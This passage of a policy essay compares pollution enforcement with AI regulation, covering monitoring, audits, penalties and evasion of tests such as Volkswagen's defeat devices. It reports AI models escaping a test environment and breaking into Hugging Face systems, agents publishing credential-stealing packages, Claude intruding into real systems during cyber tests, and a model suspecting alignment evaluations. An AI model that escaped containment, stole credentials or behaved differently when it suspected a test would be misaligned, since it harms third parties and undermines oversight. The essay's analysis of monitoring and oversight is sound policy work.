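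The American frontier laws give developers much less reason to keep old models. The report that California requires with a new frontier model costs very little compared with training the model, so hardly anyone would keep selling an old one to avoid writing it. If new models needed an official approval that took a year, developers would have a much stronger incentive to keep old ones.

Competition also leads developers to retire AI models much sooner than power plants are retired, at least when customers reach the models through the developer's servers. A new model may have both better safeguards and more dangerous abilities, so a rule that kept an older one in use for another year could make people safer or less safe, depending on which changed more.

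### Evidence on AI rules

There is very little direct evidence on how AI laws affect innovation, mainly because the laws are so new. Many of the main duties in Europe, Colorado and Illinois have not yet taken effect, and California's governor signed SB 53 only in September 2025. By comparison, Popp had seven years of data on scrubbers from after the 1990 law.

The evidence for California is mostly opinion. SB 53 covers about five to eight companies, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, and much of it requires what they already claimed to do. Anthropic endorsed the law partly for that reason. Some investors worry that start-ups will face extra costs even though the law doesn't cover them, while others see good internal controls as a sign that a company is stable. If the law mainly requires existing practice, it probably has little effect on research of any kind, just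 as a rule requiring 90 percent removal of a pollutant would change little in an industry that already removed that much.

Better evidence may come slowly. Researchers were able to compare American counties with strict and lax air rules, but SB 53 covers most of the leading American developers, which leaves few similar companies to compare them with. Patents are also a poor measure of AI research, because companies keep many methods secret and publish others freely. The EU's data protection law has a longer record, having applied since 2018, but it restricts how a very wide range of organisations use personal data. Researchers could learn little from its effects about a law that makes a handful of developers write safety plans.

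Future studies should count new AI capabilities separately from new safety methods. As Taylor and colleagues point out, the market for scrubbers existed only because of regulation, since a scrubber makes nothing that a power company can sell. Some AI safety methods, though, have a market without regulation. Customers will pay for a model that follows instructions reliably, so developers already have good reason to work on that. Regulation is likely to make more difference to methods that mostly protect people who aren't the developer's customers, such as methods for detecting deception or for refusing to help with weapons while still answering honest biologists.

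Current laws only weakly reward such methods. A developer in California that halves the risk from its models must still file the same paperwork, though its reputation may improve. In Europe, where the duty follows the state of the art, a developer that invents an expensive safeguard may have to keep using it, whereas an outside firm that invented it would gain customers. The number of American companies selling scrubbers grew from one to sixteen during the 1970s, and requiring particular safety results could create a similar market in AI. Illinois's audits will create demand for auditors, but auditors sell inspections and have no direct stake in better safeguards.

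Safety work can also slow the development of new capabilities, because it uses some of the same researchers and chips. Some legislators would consider that a drawback, and others would welcome it. A study that counted only new capabilities would treat the slowdown as lost innovation, even if the researchers had spent the time inventing a better safeguard.

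## Monitoring and enforcement

Strict rules encourage companies to develop better scrubbers or safeguards only if someone can prove violations. How hard that is depends largely on how legislators write the duty. The apple juice factory described earlier is allowed to discharge an average of 60 pounds of oxygen-depleting waste a day. If the factory reports an average of 66 for June, the enforcer has nearly all the evidence it needs. If the law required only that the river stay clean enough for fish, the enforcer would also have to trace the damage to this factory, which was the difficulty under the 1965 water law.

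Most of AI developers' duties set no numerical limit, so an enforcer has to show that a company didn't publish a required document, didn't do what the document promised, or didn't meet a standard such as "state of the art".

### From permit to penalty

A Clean Water Act permit specifies what a factory must measure, where and how often it must take samples, and which laboratory methods it must use. The factory reports its results, usually every month, in a discharge monitoring report signed by a responsible official. The results are public. Anyone who knowingly lies in the report can go to prison for up to two years, while honestly reporting a small exceedance usually has minor consequences for the factory.

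The enforcer doesn't have to prove that a factory was careless or that anyone was harmed. In *Sierra Club v. Union Oil* (1987), a federal appeals court wouldn't let a refinery argue that sampling errors had caused its own reports to overstate its discharges. Some other courts allow that argument if the company has direct evidence of the error.

The maximum penalty in 2025 was $68,445 a day for each violation. Courts have treated a month's average above the limit as a violation on every day of the month, so the juice factory's bad June could cost up to

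30 × $68,445 = $2,053,350

Judges usually impose far less, after considering how serious the violation was and how much money the company saved by it.

If the government does nothing, people affected by the pollution can sue the factory themselves. They must give 60 days' notice, and they can't sue if officials are already pursuing the case diligently or if the violations have clearly ended. Any penalty goes to the US Treasury, but the court can order the polluter to pay the legal fees of those who win.

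In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), the operator of a South Carolina waste incinerator exceeded its mercury limit 489 times. The trial judge found no proof that this had harmed the environment but still imposed a penalty of $405,800. The Supreme Court let the suit proceed because local people had reasonably stopped swimming and fishing in the river. Under an ambient standard, which limits pollution in the river rather than in the discharge, the suit would probably have failed for lack of proven harm.

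### Monitors in the stack

A monthly report can miss a bad day between samples. The acid rain programme of 1990 therefore required power plants to measure sulphur dioxide continuously. Instruments in the stack record the concentration of the gas and the flow of the exhaust. Suppose 60 million cubic feet of exhaust leave the stack in an hour, and 100 parts per million of it are sulphur dioxide:

60,000,000 × 100 ÷ 1,000,000 = 6,000 cubic feet

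A cubic foot of sulphur dioxide weighs about 0.166 pounds, so the plant emitted roughly 1,000 pounds in that hour. The owner adds up the hourly emissions and must hold a permit for every ton.

When a monitor breaks, EPA fills the gap with an assumed emissions figure, which gets higher the more often the monitor fails, up to the most the plant could emit. An owner who neglects the monitor therefore uses up permits faster. A plant without enough permits owes a fixed sum for each ton it is short, originally $2,000, and must make up the missing tons the following year. EPA doesn't need to argue about fault, and plants have almost always held enough permits.

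Continuous monitors are expensive and don't exist for every pollutant. Many plants instead test their smokestack emissions once a year or less, which gives officials little information about emissions on other days.

### Inspections and fines

*Effectiveness of the EPA's Regulatory Enforcement* (Magat and Viscusi, 1990) followed 77 American pulp and paper mills in the early 1980s. An inspection reduced a mill's later discharges of oxygen-depleting waste by about 20 percent and made the mill more likely to file its reports.

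Fining one company also deters others. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied the same industry some years later. In the year after a mill was fined, the violation rate across its state fell by about two thirds. Nearly all of this drop came from the regulator's reputation, because other mills concluded that they might be fined next. Warning letters and other non-monetary penalties had no detectable effect.

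Both studies rely on the mills' own reports, so some of the improvement could exist only on paper. That seems unlikely to explain most of it, because filing a false report could lead to prison. The mills were also large and easy to find, so the results may not apply to thousands of small businesses.

EPA's national figures have improved too, though they are hard to interpret. In 2018 about 20 percent of facilities with individual water permits were in "significant noncompliance", EPA's term for the more serious violations. By 2022 about 9 percent were. But a facility can fall into this category just by failing to file its reports, so part of the decline may reflect more complete paperwork rather than cleaner water. GAO warned in 2021 that gaps in the data left EPA unsure what its measure represented.

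### Who pays the auditor

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. Factories chose and paid their own auditors, so an auditor who reported bad news could expect to lose the client.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement on 473 factories. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements to check them, and in the second year the auditors earned more for accuracy.

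Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories broke the limit for particles in their smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit. The factories then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

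The trial changed several things at once, so the effect of the central pool alone is unknown. A reform that changed only who paid, without the repeat measurements, might do less.

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the same researchers, reports another trial in Gujarat, in which officials roughly doubled the number of inspections at randomly chosen factories. Average pollution hardly changed. Officials had already been visiting the factories they suspected most, and the extra visits mostly turned up violations too mild for them to punish. Together with the American evidence, this suggests that more visits help only when they lead to a penalty that companies fear.

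### State penalties for AI developers

California can fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois set the same maximum for a first violation and raise it to $3 million for later ones, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*. These are small sums for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, although the Shimshack and Ward results suggest that even modest fines can work if companies expect them.

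MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that only state attorneys general can enforce these state AI safety laws. Californian employees who report safety problems can go to court to protect themselves, but members of the public can't sue over violations. If an attorney general is too busy or unwilling to act, nobody else can step in, whereas citizens' groups can sue polluters under the Clean Water Act.

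It would be easy to prove that a company hadn't published a safety framework, because anyone can check its website. Proving that a company didn't follow its framework is harder. If the company promised "appropriate" testing before release, the attorney general would need internal records, and an expert to explain why the testing was inappropriate.

Incident reports are the closest AI equivalent to a pollution discharge report, but California's law leaves out many serious incidents. A developer has to report the theft of a frontier model's weights only if the theft causes death or injury, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. If a foreign state stole a model and no one was killed or injured as a result, the developer wouldn't have to tell California. When an incident qualifies, the developer gives the date, the reason it qualifies, whether it involved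 internal use, and a "short and plain" description. The state's emergency office receives the reports, but the law gives it no power to demand a technical investigation or a follow-up.

Large developers must also summarize their assessments of the risk from using models internally and send the summaries to the office. LawAI notes that this has a perverse effect, because a developer that assesses these risks less thoroughly has less to send. A factory can't shorten its discharge report by testing less, because its permit sets the number of samples it must take.

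### The EU AI Office

The European Commission has had much stronger powers over general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Through its AI Office, it can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

There is little public evidence yet of how the Commission will use these powers. In one documented case, in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. OpenAI itself reported this to the public and the AI Office.

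LawAI argues that the law may not have clearly required this. The AI Act defines a serious incident by effects such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property, and lawyers tend to read "property" as physical objects. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they aren't binding. The model mainly responsible was also an internal one that OpenAI never meant to release, and the Act may not cover such models on their own. In May, OpenAI's agents flooded a registry of Ruby software with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials, and OpenAI did not report the incident.

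An incident report in Europe is also not an admission of wrongdoing, whereas a report of discharges above the limit is nearly enough to prove a violation. LawAI would go further and consider protecting developers from sanctions when they report incidents, as aviation regulators do for some reports. That makes sense while regulators are still learning what can go wrong. A discharge report can also serve as evidence because the factory must file it every month, whether or not anything has happened. If a developer had to report only when something went wrong, and each report led to a fine, it would have a strong reason to conclude that no incident had occurred.

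### METR at Anthropic

An outside reviewer can partly make up for weak reporting. In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) that concerned misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic's case is a chain of judgements, for example that the models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities" and that severe hidden misalignment is "very unlikely". None of these is a measurement that a reviewer could compare with a limit.

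In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say their best guess is that Anthropic was right to call the risk from misalignment low. But they attribute this mainly to the models not being capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They found the evidence far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubt that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

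Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document, so they could judge whether its conclusions followed from its evidence but couldn't check that evidence against the company's logs. The internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

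The terms for independent evaluators have since improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's, and said evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions.

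Better access produced firmer findings, but the public still can't check them. METR used this access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave outsiders relying on METR's word.

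Much can depend on how a company words its estimates. Anthropic said in its public report in August that AI had made its research less than twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the version METR saw, Anthropic gave a central estimate slightly under two and accepted that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. If two were a legal limit, a regulator couldn't tell from these figures whether Anthropic had broken it.

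Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks the science does not yet support talk of "auditing" and "verifying". Companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could check, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control.

Preparing records for METR also improved Anthropic's own monitoring, much as inspections prompted paper mills to file their reports. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems, and found three. In August, while assembling files for METR, it discovered a fourth in transcripts the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

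### The Illinois audit

From 2028, Illinois will require annual audits to check whether each large developer complied with the law's requirements for its safety framework. Within 30 days of receiving the results, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and it must keep the full version while the model is in use and for five years afterward, according to KPMG.

In Illinois, the developer will choose and pay the auditor, as Gujarat's factories did before the trial. Auditors may be even more tempted to report favorably in Illinois, because there are only a handful of clients and losing one would mean losing a large part of the market. Illinois could instead collect a fee from developers, assign the auditors itself, and have a second team repeat some of their work. One of the three states already makes large developers share the cost of running its law, so a fee for audits would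 be a fairly small step.

Repeat checks would be harder to arrange for AI than in Gujarat, where an engineer could put another probe in the same chimney. Two auditors can both confirm that a developer ran a test it had promised, but they may honestly disagree about whether the test was good enough.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 shows how enforcement of an AI law can fail. The law, which the city has enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results and notify applicants. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and race, but the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply even if the audit finds large disparities.

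In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices to applicants. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools. The law covers only a tool that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell a violation from an exemption, which is why the researchers called the result "null compliance". By contrast, a factory with a discharge permit has to file its report even for a month when it discharged nothing, so a missing report is a violation.

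In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its law on hiring tools. The responsible department had received two complaints in about two years. When the auditors called the city's helpline to complain about hiring tools, operators misdirected three quarters of the calls. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while the auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

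Enforcement that relies on complaints works better for noise or rudeness than for hiring software, because rejected applicants rarely know that a tool was involved. The penalties were also low, at up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, although each day can count as a separate violation. But the department would have struggled to enforce the law even with larger fines, because it found one problem where auditors found 17.

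### What an AI discharge report would contain

Enforcers can already prove breaches of some duties on models and some on uses. For a model, they can establish whether a developer published its framework, reported an incident within 72 hours, encrypted the weights and logged everyone who opened them. For a hiring tool, they can calculate selection rates from records the software usually keeps anyway. They can't establish that the risk of losing control of a model is acceptably low, or that a given model raised the national level of fraud.

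Selection rates, the shares of applicants from each group who are chosen, are AI law's closest equivalent to pounds of pollutant a day, so violations of a limit on bias in hiring would be easier to prove than violations of most limits on models. Monitoring so many employers would be difficult, but a legislature could reduce the number of reports by requiring each software vendor to file one for all its customers.

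A useful report would copy the parts of the factory's form that make it good evidence.

| Factory's report | Report on a model | Report on a hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| A named pipe | A named version and its safeguards, including models used only inside the company | A named version, and the employers using it |
| An approved laboratory method | A set of harmful requests that an independent body keeps secret and updates | Selection rates by sex and race, which every vendor counts the same way |
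| The result beside the limit | Requests that got through, beside the maximum allowed | The lowest group's rate as a share of the highest, beside 0.8 |
| A filing every month, even with no discharge | A filing every quarter, even with no incidents | A filing every year, even if the employer considers its tool exempt |
| Records for inspectors | Logs that an outsider can search again | Applications, scores and decisions |

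Developers could probably soon publish a report like this for their misuse filters. For deception and loss of control, they could at first report only how well their monitoring works. An outside team could plant 200 harmless imitations of forbidden behaviour among the model's logs. If the developer's monitor flagged 190 of them, the developer would report a miss rate of 5 percent. That figure wouldn't measure how often the model misbehaves, and a real attempt at deception might be harder to detect than an imitation.

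The regulator would also need a rule for gaps in monitoring, like EPA's rule for broken stack monitors. A developer would have to list the logs its monitor hadn't covered and treat them as unsafe until somebody had searched them. Under that rule, Anthropic would have had to account for the transcripts its first search missed before reporting a total of three incidents.

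## Evasion of tests, thresholds and monitors

A factory owner can file every report on time and still mislead officials by making the factory look clean whenever somebody measures. The method depends on the kind of rule. A carmaker can design a car around the test it has to pass. A state whose air has to meet a target can send the pollution elsewhere, or cut it only on the days that count toward the target. An owner who would face extra duties above a certain size can keep the factory just below that size. Some of this is fraud, but much of it is legal, and legislators need different remedies for each.

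### Engines that recognised the test

In the 1990s EPA tested heavy truck engines with a 20-minute laboratory test. According to the government's complaint, manufacturers had programmed their engines to stay within the limit for nitrogen oxides during the test and to relax the pollution controls during ordinary highway driving. The engines then emitted up to three times the limit. EPA discovered this in 1997 when it tested one company's engine. The Justice Department's *DOJ, EPA Announce One Billion Dollar Settlement With Diesel Engine Industry* (1998) reports that seven manufacturers with 95 percent of the American market made 1.3 million of these engines. In 1998 alone the engines emitted 1.3 million tons more nitrogen oxides than they should have, about 6 percent of the total from the country's vehicles and industry.

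The companies settled for more than $1 billion, of which only $83.4 million was a penalty. Most of the rest went to building cleaner engines and repairing old ones. The companies also had to pass additional tests to show that their new engines had no *defeat devices*, the legal term for parts or software that weaken pollution controls outside the test.

In 2006, Volkswagen engineers began to design a diesel engine for stricter American limits on nitrogen oxides, but found that they couldn't meet the limits with a car that enough people would buy. So they wrote software that recognised the official test, which was possible because EPA publishes the speeds the car must follow. The car met the limits in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount on the road, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. Volkswagen sold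 about 590,000 of these cars in the United States.

Around 2012 parts began to fail, and Volkswagen's engineers suspected that the clean mode was overstressing the exhaust system. They rewrote the software so that the car would start in its dirty mode and switch to the clean mode only when it detected a test, partly from the angle of the steering wheel. Volkswagen installed the new software in cars it had already sold and described it to customers and regulators as an improvement.

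The routine checks on customers' cars missed all of this, presumably because they used the same driving cycles. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group. They published their study in March 2014. Volkswagen employees then spent about 18 months giving regulators innocent explanations they knew were false.

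In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay $4.3 billion, on top of earlier settlements worth $15.7 billion. Together, these come to about $34,000 for each affected car. A grand jury also indicted six executives and employees.

Coglianese and Nash argue in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* that EPA could have anticipated Volkswagen's scheme from the truck case. Their article on that case, *The Law of the Test*, argues more broadly that performance standards leave firms free to design a product that passes the test and does little else. How well a performance standard works therefore depends on its test.

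Regulators do seem to have missed a warning. In 1995 General Motors paid $45 million over devices in 500,000 Cadillacs that increased carbon monoxide when the climate control was on, so EPA knew that carmakers used such devices too. After 1998 regulators improved on-road testing of heavy trucks with portable instruments, but evidently didn't test enough cars this way.

### Tall smokestacks

States check most ambient air standards with monitors near the ground. In the early 1970s power companies found they could help an area meet the standards by building taller smokestacks, which release gas higher up and let the wind spread it. The United States had two stacks above 500 feet in 1970 and more than 180 by 1985, according to GAO's *Information on Tall Smokestacks and Their Contribution to Interstate Transport of Air Pollution* (2011).

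A taller stack doesn't reduce total pollution. It generally carries sulphur dioxide further and gives it more time to turn into fine particles and acid rain, so the pollution affects people in downwind states instead of the plant's neighbours. GAO's experts couldn't say how much of the downwind damage was due to stack height, because weather and the temperature of the gas also affect it.

In 1977 Congress left companies free to build stacks as high as they liked but stopped states from counting the extra height when they set a plant's emission limit. A stack gets credit only for the height it needs to keep nearby buildings from dragging the smoke down to the ground. For newer stacks, the usual formula is

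creditable height = building height + 1.5 × (building height or width, whichever is less)

Suppose the power station's main building is 200 feet high and 300 feet wide. The creditable height is

200 + 1.5 × 200 = 500 feet

If the company builds an 800-foot stack, the state must calculate the plant's limit as if the stack were 500 feet tall. The extra 300 feet may help the neighbours, but it doesn't raise the plant's limit.

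EPA finished the detailed rules only in 1985, and a court largely upheld them three years later. GAO was able to compare 48 tall stacks built since then with the maximum height that could count towards their emission limits, and 17 were taller. The companies gave reasons such as getting smoke over the walls of a valley, which is plausible because the extra height no longer earned them a looser limit. The acid rain programme of 1990 went further by making plants hold a permit for every ton they emitted, wherever it came down.

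### Cleaner air on monitoring days

Many particle monitors run only one day in six because somebody has to collect and weigh the filters. EPA publishes the schedule before the year begins. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite measurements from 2001 to 2013 to examine pollution on the other five days at 1,193 of these sites.

Particle pollution was 1.6 percent lower on monitored days than on unmonitored days. No natural cycle matches EPA's six-day monitoring schedule, so the schedule is the likely cause. Zou found no such gap around monitors that ran every day, or around monitors for toxic pollutants that had no legal limit. At 490 sites where a monitor was retired, the gap closed afterwards.

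The gap in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days was small overall, at 1.6 percent, but it was over 7 percent in months after a county's particle readings had exceeded the legal standard, and almost nothing when the air had recently been good. Someone was apparently cutting pollution on monitored days when a bad reading would have the worst consequences. Local governments may be partly responsible, since a county that fails the standard faces stricter rules and its state can lose highway money. They were about 10 percent more likely to issue public warnings, which ask people to drive less and save energy, on days when the monitors were running.

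Officials can also interfere with the monitor. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou examined more than 1,300 monitors and found that clusters of monitors in 14 metropolitan areas seemed to shut down strategically on days with pollution alerts. One monitor in Jersey City took a third fewer samples on those days. Such statistics can't establish who turned a monitor off or why.

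Taking advantage of a published monitoring schedule need not break the law, so the one-day-in-six schedule led to no prosecution like Volkswagen's. The remedy is more frequent monitoring. EPA already wanted monitors for the finest particles to run at least one day in three, though it allowed exceptions, and Zou found no significant gap on average at sites with that schedule. EPA estimated in 1993 that monitoring every day costs about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for one day in six. For roughly 600 sites, the difference is only $12 million a year. Monitoring on random days would be another solution, but EPA chose a fixed cycle because it was easier to run.

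### Just below the line

A plant that could emit 150 tons a year can avoid being classed as a "major" source by accepting a binding limit of, say, 95 tons. Its owner might meet the limit by running the plant for fewer hours or installing better controls. Regulators call such a plant a *synthetic minor* source. In 2019 the United States had 27,498 synthetic minor sources and 12,282 major sources, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Should Conduct More Oversight of Synthetic-Minor-Source Permitting* (2021).

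This is legal, and often good for the air. The plant in the example gives up permission to emit 55 tons of pollution, and its owner avoids some expensive requirements. But the public benefits only if the plant keeps to its limit, and a small error can change how a plant should be classified. Suppose a natural gas site would release 1,600 tons of vapours a year without controls, and its permit assumes that a burner destroys 95 percent of them. On that assumption, the site emits 80 tons a year. If the burner actually destroys 93 percent, the site emits 112 tons and should have been classified as a major source.

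The inspector general's auditors examined 30 permits for gas facilities in Colorado and Oklahoma, and 23 did not fully meet EPA's guidance. Nearly a fifth of the individual limits lacked the evidence needed to check their accuracy. In 20 cases the permit assumed that a device removed at least 95 percent of the pollution, but nothing on file supported that figure. EPA did not routinely review such permits.

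Wood pellet factories show that a permit limit can do little to control emissions. Some had permits that only told them to emit less than 249 tons of vapours a year, just under a 250-ton threshold. A court had held in 1988 that officials can't enforce a blanket limit like this in practice. An inspector can check how many tons of pellets a factory made, but can't directly observe how much vapour it emitted over a year. The Environmental Integrity Project concluded in 2018 that many large pellet plants were over the threshold.

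EPA expects states to inspect plants with emission limits between 80 and 100 percent of the major-source threshold at least once every five years. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA Did Not Ensure that Two of the Largest Air Oversight Agencies...* (2024) identified 18 plants in Texas and 109 in the Los Angeles area that appeared to fall in this range. Over six years, officials hadn't visited 11 of the Texas plants or 27 of the Los Angeles ones. Texas replied that no law required it to keep track of them, and the Los Angeles agency denied that its plants belonged in the category. EPA's expectation is only guidance, so neither agency had clearly broken a rule.

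### Avoidance and fraud

An owner who accepts a 95-ton limit and keeps to it has deceived nobody, and neither did a company that built a tall stack before 1977. Both did what the rule rewarded, and if the result is bad, the legislature should change the rule. Volkswagen lied about what its cars emitted. Changing the rule would not have been enough in that case, because the company would have lied about complying with the new one too if it expected to get away with it.

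The truck engines are harder to classify. An article from the Independent Institute, a free-market think tank, objects that EPA accused the companies of "defeating" a standard that their engines met exactly, on EPA's own test and with controls EPA had approved. *Taking Enforcement on its Own Terms* answers a book that made a similar complaint, and defends the lawsuit as ordinary enforcement rather than a way to make new rules without the usual procedure.

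The defence seems stronger to the extent that the Clean Air Act bans defeat devices separately from setting limits, because manufacturers then had to do more than pass the test. But the critics would have a fair point about any control that EPA had approved while knowing what it did on the highway. A regulator who wants to punish evasion has to say in advance roughly how close a product's performance outside the test must be to its performance in the test.

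In *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, published in The Regulatory Review, Coglianese compares some of this behaviour to "teaching to the test". A teacher who drills pupils on last year's exam isn't cheating, but the pupils' marks will make them seem to know more than they do.

### How companies could evade AI rules

**Compute thresholds** leave developers plenty of room for lawful avoidance. The disputes over how to count fine-tuning, failed training runs and distillation suggest that two honest engineers could calculate different totals for the same model, and a company near the threshold would prefer the lower one. It could also plan a training run to finish just short of 10^26 operations. But developers have good commercial reasons to train cheaply, so a total below the threshold is not evidence of avoidance.

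A developer that stays below California's threshold is in a better legal position than a plant that qualifies as a synthetic minor source. The plant has to accept an enforceable limit to escape the heavier rules, and an inspector can ask to see its records. The developer doesn't have to promise to stay below the threshold or show anyone its calculation.

Developers can train a model on the questions in a **published test**, and the model will then score better on them than on similar questions it wasn't trained on. This may happen by accident, since developers collect enormous amounts of text, which can easily include a published test. Similarly, a vendor of hiring software could adjust its tool until it passed a bias audit on one set of applicants, without making it much fairer to others.

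A model might also detect a test without anyone having planned it. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise a test and then decide how the car should respond, whereas a model can learn during training what evaluations tend to look like without its developer intending it. Suspecting a test does not prove that a model behaves differently because of it, but evaluators can no longer assume that good behaviour in a test will continue outside it. A law against deliberate cheating gives them little help, since there may be nobody to prosecute.

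Companies can evade rules on uses of AI by describing a use differently or moving it elsewhere. If a law covers only tools that replace human judgement, an employer can describe its tool as advice to a manager. A vendor can prohibit the use of its product for hiring in its terms while knowing that customers use it that way. The operator of a banned service can move abroad, as the nudification sites already suggest.

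Some evasion of this sort would resemble the tall stacks, moving the harm to a stage that nobody measures. If officials measure discrimination only among people who apply for a job, an employer could look fair while its software discriminates in choosing who sees the advertisement.

### Tests under real conditions

After the Volkswagen scandal, EPA (2015) told manufacturers that, in addition to the standard test cycles, it might test any car under conditions the car could reasonably encounter in normal use. Volkswagen's settlement required the company to test its cars with the same type of portable equipment that had exposed its cheating. Europe added on-road tests to its approval process in 2017, according to *EU*, DieselNet's guide to the European rules.

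Europe's on-road tests seem to have worked very well. TU Dresden's *3 Lessons from the diesel emission scandal* (2025) reports that excessive emissions had been a problem across the industry, and that the tests finally made diesel cars comply with the limits. Measurements on European roads show that diesel cars built for the new tests emit about 86 percent less nitrogen oxide than an earlier generation that had to pass only laboratory tests.

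The equivalent for a hiring tool is to examine what happened to real applicants, which a regulator can do now if the records cover everyone the tool considered. For a general-purpose model that runs on the developer's servers, an evaluator could check a sample of real conversations while protecting users' privacy. This should catch common failures that the model avoids in tests, but it would be much less useful for the rarest and worst failures. Evaluators still need artificial tests for those, and the tests have to be as realistic as possible.

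### Checks without notice

In *A Historical Review of the U.S. Vehicle Emission Compliance Program*, ICCT advises regulators to vary their driving cycles, test cars on the road, and treat credible results from independent researchers as a reason to investigate. These practices make it harder for a company to know when and how someone will measure its products.

These methods transfer fairly easily to models that are already on the market. A regulator could keep its test questions secret, replace them often, and submit them through ordinary customer accounts. If a developer has published a model's weights, the regulator can download a copy and test it without telling anyone. A legislature could also protect outside researchers who test models in good faith, since a university team found excess emissions from Volkswagen cars that official checks had missed.

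Unannounced tests are much harder to run before release, because the developer has to provide the model to the evaluator and therefore knows about the test. They also don't prevent a model from responding differently when the content of a request suggests a test, although requests copied from real use would contain fewer such clues.

### No credit for moving the harm

The stack-height rule is a good precedent for dealing with lawful avoidance, because Congress removed the reward for building tall stacks without having to ban them or prove why a company had built one. An AI law could do something similar with compute. It could count some of a large model's training towards the total for a small model that learns by imitating it, and add together the parts of a model's training done by affiliated companies.

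Deciding how much to add is difficult. Engineers can calculate the height a stack needs from the dimensions of the building beside it, but there's no agreed formula for how much one model derives from another. A rule that added too much would penalise developers for real improvements in efficiency. Adding up the work of affiliates is easier because courts already know how to decide who controls a company.

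EPA's policy on plants just under the threshold would be easier to copy, but it should be a legal requirement from the start, because Texas took little notice of guidance. A state could require a developer that used more than 80 percent of the threshold, or 8 × 10^25 operations in California, to file its calculation, even though the developer had no other duties.

### Liability for false claims

Punishing fraud is the approach that needs the least adjustment for AI. A developer that rigged an evaluation and reported the result as genuine would be doing what Volkswagen did, and the law could treat it the same way. The penalties would have to be larger, however. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would be trivial compared with the cost of training a frontier model, whereas Volkswagen's scheme cost it about $20 billion and led to criminal charges against individuals.

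Prosecutors also need a specific statement that they can prove false. Volkswagen had certified that its cars met a numerical limit. If a developer says only that it considers its model's risk low, it has given an opinion, and a prosecutor would have to show that the developer didn't hold it. A law on AI fraud would work better if developers had to sign statements of fact, such as which version they tested, whether they had trained it on the test questions, how many attempts they made and whether they reported all the results. If a model learned to recognise tests by itself, the developer would not commit fraud merely by submitting its scores, but it could still be liable if it knew that the model behaved differently outside tests and didn't disclose this.

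## How the two approaches are combined

American pollution law often combines limits so that one covers what another misses. For example, a tall smokestack could help a power plant meet the local air standard, but it didn't reduce the number of permits the plant needed under the acid rain programme. Several governments now have rules on both AI models and their uses, but legislators have done much less to connect the two sets of rules.

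### Four combinations in pollution law

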